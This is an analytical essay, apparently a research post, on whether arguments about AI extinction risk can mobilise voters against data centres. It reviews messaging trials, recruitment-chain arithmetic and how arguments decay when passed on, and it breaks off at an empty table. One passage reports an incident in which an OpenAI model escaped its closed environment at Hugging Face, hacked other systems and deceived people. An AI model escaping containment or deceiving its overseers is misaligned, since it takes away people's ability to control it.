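America Is All In's *POLL RESULTS*, which analyses Heatmap's data, finds Americans "deeply receptive" to data centres powered by wind and solar. This hints at what the third group might say. America Is All In is a climate coalition that wants developers to build such data centres, so it has an interest in this finding. But if the finding is even partly right, some of the present majority would accept a data centre on better terms.

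Even if opposition to data centres is a proxy for anxiety about AI, voters may not share the proposal's concern about extinction. The anxieties Brookings describes are about work, daily life and a few executives holding too much power. A person can vote against a data centre because of AI and still think that talk of extinction is silly. Somebody would still have to persuade voters who distrust AI companies that AI could kill everyone.

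### What gets people to act

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial to find out which of AI's harms move people from concern to action. It tested 11 arguments on 3,467 people. The harms included environmental damage, lost jobs, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction caused by a superintelligence. The lab reported in Waging Nonviolence that environmental harm did the most to make people willing to act and extinction did the least. Job losses, the harm people most often mention unprompted, came well below environmental harm.

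The participants were British adults, and the lab had registered its plans in advance, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The essay also gives some of the scores on the lab's index of willingness to act:

| Argument | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index measures each argument against the most successful one. If so, the scores show the order and relative spacing of the arguments, but not how much difference any of them made. A score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act, and the index could look the same whether the environmental argument led an extra 20% of people to act or an extra 2%. An argument with the larger effect would be far more useful to a campaigner choosing what to tell a neighbour.

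The trial also included a real petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter of participants signed. A signature is better evidence than a promise to act, but the figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show which argument produced the signatures. Asking the government to regulate AI is also quite different from voting against a building. In a vote on a data centre, the environmental argument might do even better because the harm is local, and the extinction argument might do worse because one building's link to extinction is so indirect.

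Anger was the emotion most closely tied to action in the trial, ahead of fear and anxiety. This is a correlation, because the lab randomly assigned arguments, not feelings, and people already inclined to act may get angry more easily. Other research is mixed. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* reports that, in a study of 24,785 Change.org petitions, moral outrage helped petitions spread but did not always get people to sign. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that positive messages did best in a trial of 17 kinds of climate message on 31,324 US residents.

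If anger does matter, the extinction argument could still work, because people get angry when somebody knowingly puts them in danger. Several heads of AI companies have said publicly that their products might end in catastrophe. A message like "They think there's a one-in-ten chance this kills your children, and they're building it anyway" is about extinction and also gives the listener someone to be angry with. A trial that tests only one version of each argument cannot show how well the best version would do.

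### Who ran the tests

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. The strongest themes were jobs and children. The paper suggests that extinction messages fail because people push away thoughts of their own death, find exponential change hard to imagine, and see nobody to rescue in a story where everyone dies.

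All of these barriers seem possible to overcome. Campaigns against nuclear war face the same ones, except perhaps the exponential change, and they have drawn enormous crowds onto the streets. It may help that people have seen photographs of Hiroshima but have never seen a superintelligence.

Both teams have ties to campaigning, and a finding that environmental harm works best is convenient for them. Trippenbach's paper is joint work with the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI's risks, and Blue State, a campaign agency, according to Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*. Social Change Lab's funding application on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent funders and says that the lab's founder worked extensively with the protest group Extinction Rebellion. The lab's article in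 Waging Nonviolence urges climate organisers and funders to oppose data centres, and says that campaigns on data centres and AI have received over a third of the fund's grants for 2026.

That is not a good reason to dismiss the results. The lab wrote its application for AI safety campaigners, many of whom would have been happy to learn that the extinction argument works. It also randomised the arguments and registered its plan in advance, which left less room for wishful thinking. The same argument came last in both tests, which is more impressive because different arguments came first.

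*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* supports the same conclusion with a real-world comparison. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction, held its largest protest yet in London in February 2026, and about 300 people came. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead. The comparison is rather unfair, because going to a march takes far more time than signing a petition. It would be fairer to compare two petitions, or to compare attendance at the march with attendance at a typical zoning hearing.

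### When the extinction argument does better

The consulting firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk in July and August 2026 on groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who reacted to a script as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first version of the script supported its warnings of catastrophe with quotations from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

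Between the two rounds, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model from OpenAI had escaped the closed environment it was supposed to stay in, hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious replaced the quotations with this story, and the warnings became much more persuasive. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Some brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The new script included an admission that the risk sounded like Hollywood, which may have made it easier for them to make the comparison.

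The script first covered jobs, children, privacy and data centres, then Hugging Face, and only then the possibility that AI could threaten humanity by itself. Listeners had therefore already agreed with several other complaints when they heard about extinction. A citizen who keeps the second commitment by opening with extinction would be using a different and probably weaker message.

Engagious' evidence is limited because focus groups are small, nobody heard a neutral script for comparison, and participants didn't vote on anything. The second script also differed from the first in several ways, so the Hugging Face story may not be the only reason it worked better. In the first round, participants supported the six suggested policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This is awkward for the proposal, because campaigners may not need to convince people of the risk of extinction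 to win their support for regulation.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes how Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talking about extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, as some critics fear. In their experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. This suggests that a campaigner can raise extinction with a neighbour who is worried about water without talking them out of their existing objection, but it does not show that the neighbour will do any more about it.

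Kestin and Soares's survey at Harvard is a much smaller piece of evidence. It compared the views of 89 people before and after a public event on existential risk from AI. People who attend such an event are already interested in the subject and willing to sit through a discussion of it. Most people who answer the door to a campaigner have not chosen to hear about it, so even a large change of opinion in the Harvard audience would be a poor guide to how they would react.

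### Changing minds and changing behaviour

All this research tends to assume that a more convincing argument leads to more action. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption and found no support for it.

They recruited 14,779 British adults for two experiments. Each participant talked for about seven minutes with an AI model, which tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. To count as having signed, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

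The conversations increased petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also made people modestly more favourable to the petitions, but the versions that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18.

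Telling the model to pack the conversation with information about the issue was among the best ways to change people's opinions, but it was the worst of the eight ways to get signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and moving them from small commitments to larger ones raised it by 20.6. A mixture of all the approaches worked best, raising it by 23.7.

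Fifteen versions are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By a standard calculation, the first result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55, and the second is even less precise. So opinions and behaviour may still be moderately related. The participants were also paid for their attention, and signing a petition is easier than going to a polling station, let alone recruiting a neighbour.

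All eight strategies worked, and the best was only 7.5 points ahead of the worst. If data-centre votes are similar, the choice between arguing about water and arguing about extinction may matter less than whether someone has a proper conversation with the voter and asks them to do something. This is fairly encouraging for the proposal, whose third commitment is about asking, but less so for people who hope that a very good explanation of AI risk will be enough.

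Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the effects on opinion came mostly from people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the effects on behaviour came mostly from those who had. Most Americans already oppose having a data centre nearby. Suppose a campaigner explains the extinction argument to 100 people split as in Gallup's poll and convinces ten, with equal success among supporters and opponents. About seven of the ten would have opposed the data centre anyway, so at most three votes change sides. The number is probably lower, because people who already distrust data centres are likely to accept the argument more readily.

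The campaigner can hope only to make the other seven more likely to vote, sign petitions or recruit other people. Their worries about bills and water may already be enough for that. The extinction argument might make the vote feel more important to them, or make them wonder whether the campaign is run by cranks.

### The experiment that would settle it

These studies measure opinions, willingness to act, reactions in a focus group and signatures on petitions about other issues. None measures whether the extinction argument changes how people vote on a real data centre.

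Researchers could test which reasons change votes by sending randomly chosen households a leaflet about extinction, a leaflet about bills and water, or nothing before a local ballot. Because the ballot is secret, they would have to ask people afterwards how they had voted. Suppose that 77% would vote against data centres without a leaflet and that the extinction leaflet raises this to 79%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need answers from about 7,000 voters who got that leaflet and 7,000 who got none. Harwood, North Dakota, would be too small for this experiment, because only 430 people voted on its measure.

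A study could pool results from many towns, and the dozens of measures in November would have been a good opportunity. Turnout would be easier to study than vote choice, because American election records show who voted but not how they voted. If the extinction leaflet brought more people to the polls than the one about water, supporters of the proposal would have their first direct evidence that the reason they care about can bring out voters whom the usual reasons don't. If it brought fewer, campaigners would turn out fewer voters by talking about extinction than by talking about water.

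## How a commitment spreads from person to person

Someone who promises to vote against data centres adds one vote. If they also find other people, who go on to find more, they could add thousands of votes or almost none, depending on how many new recruiters each supporter brings in. Epidemiologists use the same quantity to describe infections. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new committed people that each committed person recruits, and it depends on three figures:

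*R = people asked × share who agree × share of those who go on to recruit at the same rate*

If a supporter asks ten people, two of them agree, and 40% of those who agree go on to ask ten people of their own, then R, the average number of new recruiters per recruiter, is 10 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.8. The first supporter leads to an average of 0.8 new recruiters, who lead to 0.64 more, then 0.51, and so on. The average total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or about five recruiters, including the first supporter.

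Those five keep all three commitments. They also persuade about six more people to promise to vote against data centres, but those six never recruit anyone. One starter produces about 11 promised votes, compared with three if the starter had been the only one to ask others. So a chain can be well worth starting even if it is sure to die out.

If 60% of those who agree go on to recruit, R rises to 1.2 and each round is on average larger than the last. Most chains would still die out, because a few unlucky results can end a chain while it is small. Suppose the number of new recruiters each recruiter finds follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. About 30% of starters then find none. A chain dies out only if every branch does, so the chance of dying out, *q*, satisfies *q* = e^(1.2(*q* − 1)), which gives about 69%.

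| R | Average number of recruiters, counting the starter | Chance that the chain dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 100% |
| 1.2 | grows until new people run short | 69% |
| 2 | grows until new people run short | 20% |

A campaign can protect itself against bad luck by having more starters. If each recruiter brings in an average of 1.2 more recruiters (R = 1.2), the chains from ten separate starters would all die out only about 2% of the time. More starters also help when R is low. Raising R from 0.2 to 0.3 makes the average chain only 14% longer, while doubling the number of starters doubles the expected number of recruiters. But raising R from 0.8 to 0.9 also doubles the expected number of recruiters, because the average chain becomes twice as long.

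Growth can be slow even when R is above 1. At an R of 1.2, a single starter needs about 38 rounds of recruiting to reach an average of 1,000 new recruiters a round, compared with ten rounds at an R of 2. If each round takes a month, 38 rounds take more than three years, which is longer than the period in which Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover.

### When friends share friends

These calculations assume that everyone a supporter asks is hearing the request for the first time. As a chain grows, supporters increasingly ask people who have already been asked by someone else. If nobody changes their mind on a second request, R falls in proportion to the share of contacts who are still new. If R starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 once more than a sixth of the people being asked have already heard the request.

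A chain can reach that point long before a sixth of the town has heard about it, because friends tend to know each other. If Anna recruits Ben, several of Ben's ten closest friends are probably Anna's friends too. The most willing people also tend to say yes early, so later recruiters are asking more reluctant people.

Even one round of asking can reach some people more than once. Vote Rev Action Fund's *High-traffic pledge collection* (2024) describes a trial in which canvassers in four states stopped people in public places and asked each to promise to remind up to five friends to vote. After other exclusions, the list held 83,447 friends. The researchers then removed about 14% because pledgers or friends appeared more than once, and another 4% because someone was listed as both a pledger and a friend. Some of this duplication came from people pledging twice, but much of it probably came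 from different pledgers naming the same friend.

Shared friends can also help if people need encouragement from more than one person before they act. The sociologist Damon Centola tested this in a 2010 experiment by placing 1,528 people in artificial online networks. Each person had a few anonymous "health buddies" and was notified when one of them joined a health forum. Some networks were clustered, so that a person's buddies were often connected to each other, while others linked people at random. About 54% of people joined the forum in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones, because people in clusters were more likely to hear that several buddies had joined.

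A promise to oppose data centres because AI might kill everyone is much odder than joining a health forum, so it probably needs repeated encouragement even more. Three supporters who all talk to the same neighbour might do better than three who each talk to a different one, although they would reach fewer people. The definition of R above leaves out this effect because it gives each request the same chance of success, no matter how many came before it.

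### Housemates and close friends

*Is Voting Contagious?* (Nickerson, 2008) measured how voting spreads within households. Canvassers visited homes with two registered voters and gave whoever opened the door either an appeal to vote or a pitch about recycling. The recycling pitch allowed the study to compare only homes where someone answered, because people who answer the door may differ from those who don't. The canvassers spoke to only one voter in each home, so any effect on the other had to come through the one who answered the door.

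*Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) reports that in canvassing experiments in Denver and Minneapolis before the 2002 congressional primaries, the appeal raised turnout by 9.8 percentage points among people who answered the door and by about six points among their housemates. About 60% of the effect therefore passed to housemates who had never met the canvasser.

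Phone calls seem to have similar effects. *Causal Spillover Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (2020) reanalyses a trial by Foos and de Rooij in 5,190 two-voter households in Birmingham, England. It estimates that a call to one person made the other about ten percentage points more likely to vote.

If 60% of the effect passed on at every step, the total effect would eventually be two and a half times the original. But a housemate is about the easiest person to influence, and a home with two voters has no third person to pass the message to. Researchers tested for influence between homes in a trial of about 70,000 people in Chicago, which Aronow and colleagues also describe. Before a special election in 2009, they sent people letters that revealed whether a member of their household had voted in the past. In some neighbourhoods every household got a letter, while in others half of the households,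 only one or none did. The letters raised turnout, and there was some evidence that the effect spread within households, but none that it reached the neighbours.

Facebook's experiments did find influence beyond the home. On the day of the 2010 congressional election, 61 million users took part in a trial of a message encouraging them to vote. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports that the message directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and led another 280,000 to vote through their friends. Only close friends, who interacted often on Facebook and probably knew each other in person, had this influence.

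Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. Most users saw a banner with a link to polling places, a button for telling friends they had voted, and the names of some friends who already had. Being shown the messages made a person about 0.24 percentage points more likely to vote, and each close friend who was shown the banner added about 0.10 points. Users had around five close friends each, so the messages mobilised about two friends for every person they mobilised directly.

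The experiment measured influence from one person to the next, but not whether those friends went on to mobilise anyone else, so this ratio is not an R of 2. Facebook also delivered the message, so users didn't have to recruit anyone. The ratio is imprecise too, because the direct effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.44 points. Even if the estimated effect on friends were exactly right, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 17.

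### Chain letters

Chain letters come closer to the proposal, because each recipient has to act and then pass the request on. In 2008, David Liben-Nowell and Jon Kleinberg reconstructed the spread of an email petition against the Iraq war. Each signatory added their name to the list and forwarded it, so every copy recorded its route, and hundreds of copies had ended up in public archives. The reconstructed tree of about 18,000 signatories was long and thin. More than 90% of them had exactly one successor in the tree, and a typical signatory was nearly 300 steps from the start.

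This shows that a request can pass through hundreds of people without anybody in charge, but not that it is likely to. Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson pointed out in 2010 that a simple random process like the one behind the table above can produce the same long, thin shape if researchers see only the rare chains that grew large. Researchers miss the small chains because nobody archives a petition that dies after a few emails.

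In 2012 Sharad Goel, Duncan Watts and Daniel Goldstein counted cascades of every size in seven online settings, including games and Twitter. Most cascades ended within one step of the person who started them, and long chains of referral were extremely rare. Even in the largest cascades, most people had joined through a few very active individuals. If commitments about data centres spread in the same way, nearly all new supporters will come directly from the people who start spreading them, and a campaign will grow mainly by finding more of those people.

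### Asking friends to vote

Political campaigns have tried to organise this sort of influence by asking volunteers to contact people they know, a method called relational organising. The strongest result comes from *Turnout Nation* (Green and McClellan, 2020), a trial that a non-partisan group of the same name ran before local elections in November 2019. Each of 43 volunteer "captains" listed about 20 friends, relatives or acquaintances. The group randomly chose half of the names on each list for the captain to pursue, and the captain left the others alone.

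*Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout* (Schein, Vafa and colleagues) studied an app called Outvote in the months before the 2018 midterms. Users queued friends to text, and the app randomly skipped 5% of them, which created a comparison group without getting in the users' way. *The Effectiveness of a Neighbor-to-Neighbor Get-Out-the-Vote Program* (Handan-Nader, Ho and colleagues) followed 1,009 volunteers in Virginia, each with at least three nearby voters to contact before the 2017 state elections. Vote Rev Action Fund asked passers-by in Georgia to text five friends or relatives on the spot before the 2022 Senate runoff.

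| Trial | Rise in turnout | How well volunteers followed through |
|---|---|---|
| Green and McClellan | 13.2 points | Organisers checked on captains, very often in Ohio and less elsewhere |
| Schein and colleagues | 8.3 points for friends who got a text because the app didn't skip them | Only 29% of the friends due to get a text received one |
| Handan-Nader and colleagues | 2.3% for volunteers working near home | 34% of all volunteers never opened their list |
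| Vote Rev Action Fund | 0.51 points, possibly due to chance | Passers-by sent the texts while the canvasser was there |

Volunteers often don't do what they signed up for. The typical Outvote user queued 22 friends at a time but often stopped before texting them all. In Virginia, 76% of volunteers took no more than their first three voters, and the rise in turnout came mainly from the first voter on each list. This matters for R because the people at the end of a supporter's list of ten may get a half-hearted request or none.

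The captains did best in Ohio, where an experienced organiser went through each captain's ten names individually and, in the last ten days, contacted captains so often that "it felt like I was badgering them". Turnout there rose by 17.1 points, compared with 9.5 in the other places. The gap could be due to chance or to other differences between the places, but it suggests that contacting captains often helps.

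A captain with ten friends added about 1.3 votes. If those votes split 77 to 23 against data centres, as they did in the median town in November, the captain would add about 0.7 votes to the restrictive side's lead. A captain who chose only friends who opposed data centres would add all 1.3. Those extra votes would be useful in a close election, but none of November's local votes on data centres was close.

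Turnout Nation's captains were also allowed to recruit more captains, which makes the group one of the few real tests of a chain. Its training material says that at least two or three of a captain's ten voters usually want to become captains themselves. If they all did, R would be 2 or 3, and a network starting with 43 captains would pass 300 after two rounds. InfluenceWatch reports that by 2021 the group claimed 256 captains in 17 states and had paid fellows who recruited captains. That growth, over about two years, looks more like steady recruiting by staff than a chain growing by itself. According to Turnout Nation's *Research Reports*, most of the captains in its 2022 Texas trial were paid. A group with an R of 2 would have little need to pay captains, though it might have had other reasons to do so in a trial.

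### Whether people keep their promises

People who promise to vote are more likely to vote, partly because they were already more likely to do so. UCS's *Building Relationships, Building Power* reports that in Cleveland, 42% of people who had promised a community group that they would vote turned out, compared with 15% in the ward as a whole. People were not randomly assigned to make the promise, so the difference is little evidence of the promise's effect.

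In 2016 Mia Costa, Brian Schaffner and Alicia Prevost ran randomised trials with the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, in which some young people were asked to pledge to vote and others got ordinary encouragement. The pledge raised turnout by 3.7 percentage points overall and by 5.6 among those who had never voted before. The gain is worthwhile but far smaller than the 27-point gap in Cleveland.

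A text from a stranger has a smaller effect. *Results from an RCT of housemate naming pledge collection* (2023) describes a trial before the 2022 Texas primary in which some voters got texts asking them to commit to voting, and others got texts asking them to remind their housemates to vote. Both texts increased the recipients' own turnout, and neither was clearly more effective. The housemate request increased it by around 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points. So asking people to recruit others may strengthen their own commitment about as much as asking them for a promise, which would slightly favour the third commitment.

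Getting people to keep a promise to recruit is harder. In the four-state trial, Vote Rev Action Fund collected promises from 30,838 people in about the two months before the 2022 midterms, then randomly chose which of them would get reminders when voting began. Turnout was only about 0.3 percentage points higher among the friends of pledgers chosen for reminders, a difference that could easily be chance. The group concluded that this way of collecting pledges had not increased turnout.

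The trial doesn't justify going that far, because everyone in it had made the promise. The reminders would also have made no difference if all the pledgers had remembered to contact their friends anyway. This seems unlikely months after a brief chat outside a shopping centre, but the trial cannot rule it out. The published academic version, *High-traffic relational pledge collection* (2024), concludes more cautiously that sending the reminders is a poor use of resources.

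Making a promise public may help people keep it. Sarah Cotterill, Peter John and Liz Richardson tested this in Manchester, England, in a campaign to collect second-hand books for school libraries. Asking households to pledge a book and offering to publish donors' names raised the share who gave from 7.3% to 8.9%. Asking for a pledge alone made no clear difference. In elections, letters threatening to tell people's neighbours whether they had voted were remarkably effective at raising turnout, according to earlier research cited by Handan-Nader and colleagues.

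Neighbours can find out whether someone voted on a data centre or is recruiting others, but not which way they voted. A public pledge should therefore do more to get people to the polls than to stop them changing their minds once they are there. It could also put people off signing up, since many who would quietly vote against a data centre would hate to be named on a list of people who think AI may end the world. Even if publicity makes each pledge stronger, it could lower R by reducing the number of pledges.

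### A rough estimate of R

No trial has measured R for the proposal, but a campaign in Florida measured something similar. *Early voter vote tripling and follow-up variants in the 2020 Florida primary* (Zucker, 2021) describes texts that asked people who had just voted early to each remind three friends to vote. About 9% agreed to the first request and nearly 12% agreed overall. Of those who agreed, 18% gave their friends' names.

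Suppose 12% of the people a supporter asks will agree, and that giving names is a fair sign of who will go on to recruit. A supporter who asks ten people then has an R of 10 × 0.12 × 0.18, or about 0.2. The average chain has 1.3 recruiters, and one starter produces about 2.5 promised votes, including the starter's own.

In Wilmington, Ohio, opponents of a data centre needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a vote. If everyone who promised to vote also signed, a campaign with an R of 0.8, as in the first example, would need about 100 starters. At the Florida rates, it would need about 440.

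The figure for the proposal could be higher, because the texts came from strangers and people are more likely to agree to a request from a friend. It could also be lower, because the people in Florida had just voted and were asked to do only something small and respectable. If each recruiter asked ten people, the two shares would have to multiply to 0.1 for R to reach 1, which is nearly five times the Florida result. This would happen if, for example, a third agreed and 30% of those became recruiters.

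### Why voting is easier to spread

Almost everyone thinks voting is good, so someone who reminds a friend to vote doesn't have to argue for it. But to accept the three commitments, the friend has to take an unfamiliar danger seriously, connect it to a particular data centre and feel able to explain this to somebody else. Experiments on turnout or on sharing messages measure a much easier kind of spread, so their results are probably closer to an upper limit for the proposal than to a forecast.

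The household studies may be an especially poor guide to how this commitment spreads. *The illusion of households as entities in social networks* (2025) discusses research suggesting that turnout spreads between housemates through social pressure rather than shared information. Someone can nag a husband into voting without telling him anything about the election. A person pressured into voting against a data centre still casts a useful vote, but has no reason of their own to recruit others and may not remember the argument well enough to repeat it accurately.

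In Florida, the texts raised turnout by 0.95 percentage points among housemates who belonged to the same party as the recipient, and by significantly less among other housemates. People seem to choose friends who already agree with them. Supporters of the proposal have plenty of such friends, since about 71% of Americans oppose having an AI data centre in their area. They could ask those friends to vote, and the trials show that this kind of request can work. But many of the new recruits would be people worried about water or electricity bills, who have accepted one of the three commitments and may not have thought about the other two.

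### Leaderless chains and snowflakes

Humans in Control (HIC), a campaign group founded in January 2026, relies on staff to keep recruiting. In an announcement on the EA Forum, HIC described its "snowflake" model, in which employees find volunteers and train them as leaders, and each leader then builds a team. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, became executive director in August. HIC seeks an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. It lists data centres among several present-day concerns but does not ask members to vote against them.

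This model can work even when R is below 1, because staff keep adding new starters. If R is 0.8, each round of recruiting takes a month and staff find 20 starters a month, the group will eventually gain about 100 recruiters a month, including those 20. A leaderless chain with the same R and 20 starters would stop after about 100 recruiters in total. Staff can also check whether volunteers do what they promised, as the organiser in Ohio did.

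Staff cost money, which limits how fast a snowflake can grow. In its application for a student programme, Humans in Control asked for at least $25,000 to launch four or more campus chapters and ideally $75,000 for up to about ten, or roughly $6,000 to $7,500 per chapter. Existing staff would supervise the chapters at no extra cost. A leaderless chain needs no budget and could outlive any organisation, so it would probably be the better choice if R were above 1.

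Humans in Control (HIC) says in its longer list of risks that in-person organising may grow too slowly to matter in the 2028 presidential election, and that people who care about AI's present harms may not want to organise around the loss of control. Volunteers might also push for policies that do nothing about the risks HIC worries about. HIC tries to prevent this through training, but in a leaderless chain nobody has the job of noticing when it happens.

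HIC reported in its announcement that it had begun forming volunteer teams and given presentations in several states, but it gave no recruitment figures. It thought it was too early to tell whether volunteers would stay, take on responsibility and build teams that carry on without close direction from staff. PauseAI has volunteers in dozens of cities, according to its guide for local organisers, but this doesn't show how many people each volunteer recruits.

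Either group could estimate R cheaply by asking new members who recruited them, then counting how many active recruiters each member brought in during, say, their first six months. The average has to include members who brought in nobody, since leaving them out would make almost any campaign look as if it were about to grow rapidly. It should exclude members who joined less than six months ago. If R turned out to be 0.2, the group would do better to pay for more organisers than to rely on members recruiting others.

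## What happens to the argument as it is passed on

A campaign that counted its recruits in this way would know how many people had joined, but not what they believed. Suppose a supporter explains the extinction argument to a friend, who explains it to a colleague, and so on until a tenth person promises to vote against data centres. The tenth person may have heard a garbled version. They may believe it in March but forget it by November, or vote no for a reason the first supporter never mentioned.

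### Fifteen chains of conversation

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied how a warning changes as people pass it on. The topic was triclosan, a widely used but controversial antibacterial agent unfamiliar to the participants. In each of 15 chains, the first person spent 18 minutes reading six articles about its benefits and harms, then discussed it with a second person for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to a third, and so on, with up to ten people in a chain. The researchers recorded the conversations and tracked 61 pieces of information.

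In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next stage and only three reached the end, all of them distorted. People also added seven new pieces, two of which survived. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest at the start. After that, each piece had about a one-in-five chance of disappearing at each retelling.

Alarming statements lasted longer than reassuring ones. According to the fitted curves, about 24% of the negative statements remained by the tenth position in the chain, compared with 11% of the positive ones. Listeners' own sense of the danger also moved a little under halfway towards the tone of what they heard. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding and a third on environmental damage.

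If the same thing happens to the extinction argument, people will remember that AI is frightening for much longer than they remember why voting against a data centre would help. Even the fear may not last among people who find it silly, because participants tended to change the message to fit what they already thought.

Written messages also change as they are passed on. In *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018), 14 chains of eight people wrote to each other about either nuclear energy or food additives. The first person in each chain read documents containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements. At each retelling, 35% to 37% of the statements were lost. Messages about nuclear energy, which participants dreaded more, became significantly more negative down the chain, while those about food additives did not. However, each topic had only seven chains, and a direct test found no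 clear difference between the two trends.

People in these experiments took part for €15 or the chance of a £20 voucher, so they had little reason to care whether the next person understood. A supporter who thinks everyone's life is at stake would probably explain the argument more carefully. In real life, a listener can also hear the argument from several people.

### Political news at second hand

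In *Through the Grapevine*, Carlson (2019) examined how information changes as it passes from official reports to news outlets and then to other people. In one experiment, a nationally representative sample read either a news article or a message that an earlier participant had written about it. Those who read a message learned significantly less. But when the message came from someone like-minded and knowledgeable, they learned the same facts as article readers, although they judged those facts differently.

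This exception should help the proposal at first, since supporters will mostly begin with friends who share their outlook. But those friends will seldom know as much as the supporter. Someone who has read several books about AI might explain the argument as well as a good article does, while the third person in the chain may have heard only ten minutes of it over lunch. *Modeling political information transmission as a game of telephone* (Carlson, 2018), an earlier experiment with longer chains, found that political information shrank and became more distorted as it passed through more people.

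### Five premises and nine retellings

The compute route has five premises, and a person needs all of them to have the whole argument. Suppose each premise has a 90% chance of surviving each retelling, independently of the others. The chance that all five survive is then 59% (0.9⁵) after one retelling and about 21% (0.9¹⁵) after three. The tenth person hears the argument after nine retellings and has less than a 1% chance of receiving all five premises.

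| Chance that a premise survives each retelling | All five survive one retelling | Three retellings | Nine retellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 86% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 21% | 0.9% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 3.5% | 0.004% |

These figures are illustrative. The bottom row uses the loss rate from the later triclosan conversations, but the premises of an argument are more closely connected than facts about a chemical. A listener who never hears that companies need large data centres can probably infer it. People may also tend to remember or forget the premises together, which would make the whole argument more likely to survive than the table suggests.

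A partial version is much more common than a complete one. If each premise has a 0.9 chance of surviving each retelling, the tenth person would hold about two of the five premises on average. Someone left with "AI could kill everyone, so vote no" has the first premise and the conclusion, which is enough to cast the vote. But if they try to recruit a neighbour who replies that the company will just build in the next county, they have no answer, because they have lost the premise about relocation.

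A person can still be right to act on an argument they can't reconstruct. Plenty of people trust their doctors and get vaccinated without being able to explain what an antibody is. But someone who hears the argument for voting against data centres tenth-hand is trusting the person who told them, who also heard it from someone else.

### How long persuasion lasts

In Wilmington, Ohio, opponents of the data centre filed their petition in March and voted in November. Someone persuaded on the doorstep could sign at once, but had to stay persuaded for about eight months to vote the same way.

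The most encouraging evidence comes from Miami, where Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested doorstep conversations about prejudice against transgender people. The study followed 501 voters who answered the door to one of 56 canvassers. For comparison, some voters talked about recycling instead. In the main conversations, which averaged about ten minutes, canvassers asked voters to describe a time when someone had judged them for being different, and then to consider whether transgender people might feel the same way.

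The conversations made voters about ten points warmer towards transgender people on a "feeling thermometer", a standard survey scale. The gain persisted in surveys three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later. After six weeks, the researchers showed everyone an attack advertisement. Its effect had faded by the three-month survey, but the conversations' effect remained.

In the study's first two surveys, the conversations made no difference to support for a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. The researchers suspected that many people in the comparison group didn't know the word "transgender", and a difference appeared only when they added a definition to the question. Campaigners who want to turn fear of AI into votes against data centres could face a similar problem, because someone who becomes worried about superintelligence might not connect that worry to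 a ballot question about rezoning four parcels of land.

Deep canvassing, as organisers call these conversations, has a mixed record on other subjects. The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, reports that Broockman and Kalla later found that phone conversations also had lasting, though smaller, effects, and that an experiment on abortion found none. In *Can deep canvassing promote anti-carceral attitudes*, conversations about sending fewer people to jail increased support after a week, but the effect was limited after people heard the other side and after six months. No study has tried the method on human extinction, and it is hard to think of a personal experience that would serve the same purpose as being judged for being different.

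Ordinary messages lose their effect faster. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* followed 2,588 people who saw either one or three messages about climate change. After a week, 32% of the effect remained with one message and 83% with three. After eight weeks, about a quarter of the time Wilmington's voters had to wait, three messages no longer had an advantage over one, and only 6% to 8% of people were still persuaded.

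Campaigns that contact voters early face the same problem. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. The averages from the existing experiments are below.

| When campaigns made contact and what the vote was about | Average shift in votes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
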